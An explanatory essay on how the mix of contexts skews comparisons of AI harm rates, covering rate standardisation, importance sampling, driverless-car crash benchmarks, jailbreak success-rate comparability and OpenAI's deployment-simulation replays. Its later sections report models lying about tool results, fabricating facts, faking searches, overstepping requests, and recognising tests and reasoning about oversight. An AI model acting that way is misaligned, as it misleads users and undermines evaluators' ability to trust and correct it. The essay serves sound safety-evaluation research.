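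Per 10,000 contexts of each type, model A fails 4 times in medical contexts and once in coding contexts, while model B fails once in medical contexts and 3 times in coding contexts. If A runs in a product where 80% of contexts are medical and B in one where 20% are, their crude rates are 3.4 and 2.6 failures per 10,000. From these rates alone, A would seem about 30% worse. On a reference mix that is half medical and half coding, the rates are 2.5 and 2.0, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5.

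The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), showed how to account for the whole crude gap. Her decomposition has one part for the difference in rates and one for the difference in mix:

R_A − R_B = Σ_c ½[q_A(c) + q_B(c)] × [f(A, c) − f(B, c)] + Σ_c ½[f(A, c) + f(B, c)] × [q_A(c) − q_B(c)]

The first sum compares the models on the average of their two mixes, which is half medical and half coding. It comes to 0.5 × (4 − 1) + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 0.5. The second sum compares the mixes using the models' average failure rates, 2.5 for medical and 2 for coding. It comes to 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.3. So 0.5 of the 0.8 gap comes from differences in the models' failure rates, and 0.3 comes from differences in what people asked them.

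That split looks more solid than it is. An analyst could also have compared the models on A's own mix, or on B's:

| Mix used to compare the models | A's rate | B's rate | Part from the models | Part from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix (80% medical) | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Average mix (50% medical) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B's mix (20% medical) | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 |

Kitagawa averages the top and bottom rows, which rank the two models in opposite order. This treats both deployments alike, but neither product has the average mix of contexts.

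The decomposition is much more informative when one model is worse in every context. Model X fails twice as often as B in both kinds of context. If 80% of X's contexts are medical and 20% of B's are, their crude rates are 2.8 and 2.6. The decomposition splits this 0.2 difference into +2.0 from the models and −1.8 from the mix of contexts, so X's easier mix offsets nearly all of the difference between the models. Any other mix, applied to both models, would also show X failing twice as often.

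Standardised rates can be noisy when the reference mix puts a lot of weight on contexts that are rare in a product's log. If B's log contains 100,000 conversations, 20,000 of which are medical, we would expect about 2 failures among the medical ones. A third would raise B's standardised rate on the half-and-half mix from 2.0 to 2.25 failures per 10,000 conversations.

The categories can also be too coarse. If A's medical users ask about drug doses and B's ask about sore knees, standardising by "medical" and "coding" does not remove that difference. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so two conversations on the same topic may be quite different contexts. Finer categories help, but if they are too fine, some cells will have no data.

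### Reweighting one deployment's records

An analyst who has records from one deployment and wants to predict another can adjust each record instead of working with category totals. A conversation of kind c gets the weight

w(c) = q_target(c) / q_source(c)

and the estimated rate is the weighted number of failures divided by the number of conversations. Suppose A's health product has logged 100,000 conversations, with 32 failures in 80,000 medical ones and 2 failures in 20,000 coding ones. To predict its rate in a product that is 20% medical, the analyst gives each medical record a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each coding record a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted total is 32 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 16 failures, or 1.6 per 10,000, which is A's true rate on that mix. But half of the weighted total comes from two coding failures, so chance has a large influence on the prediction.

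Reweighting becomes less reliable when the source product has few cases of a context. If the health product had logged only 10 coding conversations, a forecast for a product that is 80% coding would count each of them 8,000 times. A single failure among the ten would raise the estimated coding failure rate from zero to 10%. If the health product doesn't accept coding questions, q_source(c), the share of its conversations that are about coding, is zero and the weight is undefined. Permissions often create such gaps. A chatbot that can only converse has no logged contexts in which it could delete a file, so reweighting its logs can't predict what the same model would do as an agent.

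Reweighting also assumes that f(m, c) is the same in both places, which is true only if the description of c includes everything that affects the model's behaviour.

### Oversampling rare failures

A tester who designs the test can choose q_source(c) deliberately and reweight the results, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a model fails only in one unusual kind of context, which makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and fails there 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 conversations would include about 10 of the unusual kind and would probably show no failures. If half the test conversations are of the unusual kind, the model will fail in about 50 of those 5,000. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives 0.1 failures in 10,000 conversations, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

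Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating such probabilities on very small language models with one, two or four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words, they estimated how often the model would predict a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs per case. The methods being tested could use only 65,536 inputs, usually too few for random sampling to find a single instance. Two of the methods shifted the sampling towards inputs that made the token more likely, then multiplied each result by p(x)/q(x), the input's original probability divided by its probability under the shifted sampling. These two did better than random sampling and better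 than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

The comparison slightly overstated how well all the methods work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that Wu and Hilton's scoring can't handle an estimate of zero, and that their fix used the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. A more basic limit is that testers have to find inputs that cause the failure before they can oversample them, and Wu and Hilton expect importance sampling to fail where that search fails. They also had an exact formula for p(x), which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot.

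Angell and colleagues oversample answers instead of inputs. They estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer to one request, which is a single value of f(m, c). They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance from the altered model and a 1 in 10,000 chance from the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original could, or the estimate will miss some harmful answers. The method matched the results of repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Fewer samples are therefore needed to fill in the table of failure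 rates, but the method doesn't measure how often each request comes up.

### Randomly assigning users to models

Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison available because, unlike these corrections, it doesn't depend on having recorded the right features of each context. If a company randomly assigns each user of one product to model A or model B, the two groups will on average be alike in topic, age, mood, skill and everything else, including features nobody recorded. A difference in harm larger than chance would produce must then come from the models.

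*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical medical trial to show what such a result does and doesn't establish. Researchers randomly assign patients to standard care or a new treatment, and after three years 40% of the standard-care group and 65% of the new-treatment group are alive. These numbers describe the patients in the trial. To say that the treatment is better in general, the researchers also need to show that the difference isn't due to chance, that it applies to a wider group of patients, and that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, given side effects and cost.

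Whether model A or model B appears worse depends on the mix of contexts in the trial. A would appear worse in a product where 80% of contexts are medical, and B would appear worse in an equally careful trial where 20% are. Randomisation gives both models the same mix of contexts, but it doesn't ensure that the mix is representative of other products.

Rare failures also require very large trials. When 80% of conversations are medical, and the rates are 3.4 and 1.4 per 10,000, a company would need about 94,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When the mix is evenly divided, and the rates are 2.5 and 2.0, it would need about 1.4 million. Only the company that runs the product can run such a trial, and it may not want to give half of its users a model it suspects is worse. OpenAI has tried a less costly approach in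 which a new model answers recorded conversations.

### Crash benchmarks for automated cars

Researchers who study driverless cars cannot randomly assign city traffic to human and automated drivers, so they have had to adjust for exposure. They usually measure it in miles, and they have taken this adjustment further than anyone has with chatbots. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study of 7.1 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver. The taxis had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

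Dividing by miles doesn't account for where and when the cars drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a fair comparison must also match geography, road type and operating conditions. One option is to compare cars within a single city, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did for San Francisco. It found that automated cars with a human safety driver had about as many crashes per million miles as Uber drivers. Among driverless cars, Waymo's crashed less often than the human benchmark and Cruise's more often.

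Driving conditions vary even within one city. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), Waymo gives the example of a fleet that works late at night in dense city centres, while most human driving happens by day on familiar routes. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) aligns human crash rates with the places and times in which an automated fleet operates. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) adds separate benchmarks for freeways, since earlier ones covered only surface streets. Without separate freeway benchmarks, a taxi service's crude crash rate could change when it started using freeways, even if its cars drove exactly as before.

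In effect, these benchmarks use the automated fleet's own mix as the reference mix:

Expected human crashes = miles × Σ_c q_fleet(c) × (human crash rate in c)

Weighting human crash rates by where a fleet drives estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same miles, but it is less suited to comparing two automated fleets. Suppose human drivers crash 2 times per million miles in the suburbs and 6 times downtown, and two companies run identical cars that crash once per million miles in the suburbs and 5 times downtown. The company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs has 1.4 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 expected for human drivers, a 42% reduction. The company that does 90% of its driving downtown has 4.6, compared with 5.6, an 18% reduction. Each percentage is a fair comparison with human drivers, but the two differ because the companies drive different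 mixes of suburban and downtown miles. The same problem would arise if two AI companies each reported how much better their model was than a human professional on their own customers' requests.

Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few crashes, even after more than 200 million miles, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Most of these benchmarks for human drivers also come from Waymo's own researchers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer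 than recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

Many operators of automated driving systems (ADS) don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage but can't measure crash rates. If a safer car cut intersection crashes from 40 to 4 and rear-end crashes from 60 to 30, the rear-end share would rise from 60% to 88% even though the number of such crashes halved. The same caution applies to AI incident databases, which also lack a count of uses.

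### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, gives the most detailed public figures on how a harm rate varies with the context mix for AI assistants. The study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to believe false things, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. Claude models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them.

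The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about society and culture or health and wellness, and below 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of traffic. Because software conversations keep the overall rate low, it would rise if programmers moved to a different product, even if the model stayed the same.

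Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The context mix explains some of this, since the six highest-risk domains all became more common. But the rates within those domains rose too, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the changing mix can't be the whole explanation. The mix could still account for most of the increase. In an invented example, high-risk domains grow from 10% to 15% of conversations, their rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the rate elsewhere stays at 0.5%. The overall rate then rises from 0.95% to 1.325%, and by Kitagawa's formula two-thirds of that increase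 comes from the mix.

Sharma and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the rest of the increase to the model, although it roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise took several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden step. Signs of vulnerability among users also increased substantially. People may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and emotionally charged conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations. All of these changes would raise the rate within a domain while f(m, c) stayed the same, because a domain like "relationships" is broad and the contexts inside it can change.

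The study therefore shows a rise that the mix of domains can't fully explain, but it does not identify the cause. To test the models' contribution to the rise, Anthropic would need to give old and new models the same conversations or assign users to them at random. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so that other companies can make similar measurements. They expect rates to differ between companies partly because the models behave differently and partly because different models attract different people, so using the same instructions would not by itself make the crude rates comparable.

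### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues show how comparisons between models can go wrong even in a laboratory, where the tester writes all the prompts and so seems to control exposure. They examine attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. They argue that comparing these rates requires that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

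Comparisons often break the first condition by using different units of use. One published comparison reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each request under various settings and picked the most promising, while the older method generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate per answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, and most of the apparent improvement came from the repetition. In another test, they asked a model the original harmful questions 50 times each, with its word choice made highly random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks scored 88% in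 an earlier study, though with a different judge.

Poorly chosen prompts can break the second condition. A set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering the others is useful, but it raises a model's failure rate. Testing every model on such a set would measure harm poorly, even though the contexts would be the same.

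Grading errors can also differ between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes on one system and 90% on the other, with false alarms on 16% and 30% of failed attacks. This can happen in practice. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two automated judges often mistook for compliance. A tester who has people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model can estimate TPR and FPR and correct the rates.

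*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this critique qualitative because it doesn't measure the size of the resulting gap in the evidence or identify where more data would close it. That is fair, but more data would only have made the wrong comparison more precise in the example of the 392 answers.

### Who chooses the reference mix

Once the units, contexts and grading match, someone still has to choose the reference mix of contexts, q_ref(c). For models like A and B, this choice determines which one gets the lower expected-harm score. A's developer would prefer a mix that is less than 40% medical, and B's developer would prefer one that is more than 40% medical. The reference mix therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

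The common set of contexts could match current traffic, so that the rates describe harm people are experiencing now. But traffic differs between companies and changes over time. A mix copied from Claude's users would be about 40% software development and would give little weight to the personal conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates.

Equal weights avoid favouring any company's customers, but the result depends on how the tester divides up the categories. If the tester splits "coding" into "websites", "databases", "games" and "phone apps" but leaves "medical" whole, coding's share of the total weight rises from half to four-fifths, and A overtakes B on the same test results.

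A regulator might prefer to emphasise high-stakes cases. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, do this for bias, meaning unfair differences in how a model treats people from different groups. They sort nine uses of language models into three tiers. Medical, legal, hiring and mental-health uses count as severe and get a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. The HALF score is a weighted average of fairness scores on 12 datasets, where higher is better:

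HALF(m) = 100 × Σ_d w_d s_(m,d) / Σ_d w_d

Here s_(m,d) is model m's score on dataset d and w_d is the dataset's weight. The weights represent only severity, so the formula implicitly treats the 12 datasets as equally common contexts. Each dataset gets its own weight, so a tier's total weight depends as much on how many datasets it contains as on the 3:2:1 ratio. The severe tier contains six of the 12 datasets and carries 18 of the 27 points, or two-thirds of the weight. If the ratio applied to whole tiers, the severe tier would carry half. Mental health has two datasets and law has one, so mental health counts twice as much as law, although both are in the severe tier.

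Mekky and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the weights considerably change the ranking of eight models. The 12 scores they list for Claude 4 average 60.9, but their column of unweighted results gives 76.3. If we recalculate unweighted averages from the listed scores, the weights swap only two pairs of models: o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are close, and two small Llama models, which are almost tied.

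Changing which datasets are included can matter more. The formula allows a tester to leave out missing datasets and divide by the remaining weights. This gives each model its own reference mix, although Mekky and colleagues say it keeps models comparable. GPT-4.1 scores 47.6 and DeepSeek V3 scores 52.1. If GPT-4.1 had no result for the mental-health dataset on which it scored only 0.10, its total would rise to 52.3 and it would move ahead of DeepSeek V3.

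Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers involve subjective judgement and advise users to set their own weights, which anyone can do because the score for every dataset is published. If a hospital counted only the two medical datasets, o4-mini would score higher than Claude 4 (0.76 against 0.71). If a school counted only the education dataset, Llama 3B would rank first with 0.87 and o4-mini second from last with 0.25.

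## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A tester can take a reference mix from real use instead of inventing one. OpenAI does this by collecting conversations that people had with an older model and having a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation. Its aim is to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. A natural interpretation is that the method also holds exposure fixed, because the new model answers the same messages as the old one. A replay can therefore fail as a forecast and still be a fair comparison of two models.

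### How a replay works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the message and any earlier exchanges in the conversation, and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product.

An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. For each kind the researchers already track, a language model with fixed instructions grades every reply, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade its real conversations the same way and check how close the forecast was.

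Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering openings from model Y's deployment. For one kind of misbehaviour, r(X → Y) is the rate in those replies, and r(X) is the rate in production, meaning real use after X's release. So r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves on GPT-5.2's openings, and it serves as a forecast of r(5.4). In terms of failure rates and context mixes,

r(X → Y) = Σ_c q_Y(c) × f(X, c)

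where q_Y(c) is the context mix in Y's deployment. This is a standardised rate with Y's deployment as the reference mix. Comparing r(X → Y) with r(Y → Y) changes the model and keeps the contexts, while comparing r(X → Y) with r(X → X) changes the contexts and keeps the model.

OpenAI has used replays to compare models as well as to forecast. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, testers had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same openings from coding work inside the company. They did this to estimate the models' "relative propensities" so that changes in use wouldn't affect the comparison.

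The rate r leaves out volume and usually severity. It includes the effect of safeguards only if the tester runs the replay with them on. The chat rates in the GPT-5.5 card are for the model alone, so OpenAI expects lower rates in the product. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations with OpenAI's full set of safeguards running, so their rates are for the deployed system and combine f with b.

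### How good the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They come from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. These nine refine a list from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which three members of the same team posted on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025.

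The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through the API or the Codex coding agent. Even the production rates therefore cover only part of what people do with these models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the production results, so the April forecasts were still blind.

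OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of its forecasts as a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A method can get a high correlation just by ranking the categories in roughly the right order, because some are hundreds of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and production, and using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87.

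These are five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.2, when the simulation had predicted it would do so half as often.

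The results don't support Williams and colleagues' prediction that their simulation would forecast better than assuming nothing changes from one model to the next. They scored each method by how improbable the observed counts were under its forecasts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). A few common categories dominate that average. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and its loss on calculator hacking made it worse overall.

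The simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is some evidence that replays detect large changes. However, using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, which is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

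The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content, in its safety reports. The rates for those nine kinds changed by at least a factor of 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

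Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model passed every prompt. Without those ties, replaying real conversations was right on nine out of ten changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the totals were 20 and 16. Prompts selected for difficulty are useful for learning how a model handles difficult prompts, but they are a weaker guide to how it will behave in ordinary traffic.

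### Changed contexts and imperfect simulation

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

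r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket changes only the openings, so it measures the effect of changed contexts. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4 on its own openings with what it actually did, so it measures the quality of the simulation. The two errors can partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

For GPT-5.4, imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 in that error. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulation was imperfect mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed.

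The study also compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes came with new models. For many categories, the difference between two models' crude rates could therefore depend more on which weeks were compared than on the models.

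Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over that model's 14 weeks, a violation with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week, so one extra case could double the weekly rate. OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, which changed the contexts but not the weights. Williams and colleagues tentatively recommend taking openings from the most recent traffic.

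### A wrong forecast that may be a fair comparison

The simulation predicted the wrong direction for only one of the 13 large changes, which was in sexual content. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the measured rate of violations rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies, while the replayed rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

Before comparing the two replayed rates, we need to know whether both models answered the same openings. Williams and colleagues list replayed rates in pairs without labelling the openings. In the pair for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, however, GPT-5.4's rate is 92.1, and they identify that number elsewhere as the rate on GPT-5.2's openings. Each pair therefore seems to put both models on the older model's openings. On this reading, both 56.2 and 37.8 come from GPT-5.1's openings, and GPT-5.2's rate in the next pair, 100.3, comes from its own:

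| Model | Openings | Sexual-content violations per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Production | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Replay of GPT-5.1's | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Replay of GPT-5.1's | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Replay of GPT-5.2's | 100.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Production | 88.7 |

If a poor simulation had caused the miss, replaying GPT-5.2 on its own openings should also have given a rate far below 88.7. It gave 100.3, which is 13% too high. With the model fixed, switching from GPT-5.1's openings to GPT-5.2's raised the rate by a factor of about 2.7. This suggests that the change in contexts caused the miss.

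In the replays, replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's openings lowers the violation rate by 18.4, or about a third. Switching to GPT-5.2's openings then raises it by 62.5, for a net rise of 44.1. The rate in production rose by 35.7, or two-thirds, and the 8.4 difference is simulation error. The forecast wrongly predicted that the production rate would fall, but it may have been right as a comparison of the models' dispositions.

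Williams and colleagues improved their software during the project, so the 37.8 and the 100.3 may come from different versions, which weakens this conclusion. A general upward shift can't explain the difference, since GPT-5.2's replayed rate is higher on its own openings in five of the nine content categories and lower in four. But an improvement that mainly affected sexual content could explain it.

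The comparison also covers only one reference mix, and the models might rank differently on GPT-5.2's openings, as models A and B did when the medical share changed. Running GPT-5.1 on those openings would test this. The openings can also change without the users changing, because GPT-5.2's openings can include its own earlier replies, which may have steered the conversation.

Violent wrongdoing shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.2's rate was 6.2 on GPT-5.1's openings, 26.2 on its own openings and 24.9 in production. Simulation quality caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4, but that doesn't seem to hold for GPT-5.2. The difference matters for forecasting because OpenAI can fix its simulation software but can't get next month's conversations in advance.

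### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A replay also addresses the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already affected alignment evaluation results.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure awareness of being tested in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded. The comparison included tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, and ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and question answering.

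| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of them to be tests, according to OpenAI, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values.

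The 98.9% figure shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a traditional test when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested in nearly every one. The other two measures come closer to what the model considers unprompted. According to the monitors that read the model's reasoning, awareness of being tested was more likely to affect its decisions in alignment tests than in replays.

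The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A commenter on a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* names tool errors and unexpected file changes as other triggers. Both occur in replays and in real use.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A model that can recognise its own style might notice that it didn't write those replies, so the measured rates may make replays look somewhat better than they would be in a forecast.

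### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the text contains nearly all the context. Coding agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the state of those systems has usually changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be dangerous, since it could leak data or delete files.

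Williams and colleagues instead have another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator has access to the original conversation, so it can return the original result if the new model makes the same call as the old one. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past calls and responses from other conversations, and read from network services without changing them.

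To check realism, a version of GPT-5.4 tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 itself continued the tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use.

Both results favour the simulation somewhat. The original conversation helps the imitator most when the new model does what the old one did, and much less when the new model does something different, which is how a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to begin. The researchers also used only tasks for which they had a complete copy of the code.

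For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, and a monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. The openings came partly from work with GPT-5.4 and partly from work with a late test version of GPT-5.5, so the reference mix didn't come from either model alone. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories. For example, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own, or to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehavior was low severity. Each model reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

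OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, it received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a deployment simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This appears to be the simulation that Socket reported. If so, the contradiction with the UK AI Security Institute's results is less puzzling, because OpenAI's employees were mostly doing ordinary coding work, while the Institute had set the models a hacking exercise.

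### WildChat as a public reference mix

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. WildChat is a public alternative with about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates in these rewritten replies differed from later production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

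Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. This is understandable because two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

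An outside tester also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat is also useful as a reference mix, apart from how accurately it forecasts. A reference mix has to give every model the same contexts and include the kinds of context that matter, but it doesn't have to match anybody's current traffic. WildChat's conversations are public, and no developer can adjust the mix after seeing the results. But developers can train on the conversations, which could make a model look better on WildChat than elsewhere. The mix also dates from 2023 and 2024, so it gives almost no weight to agents. If model X is worse than model Y only when it has tools,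 the two will score the same on WildChat.

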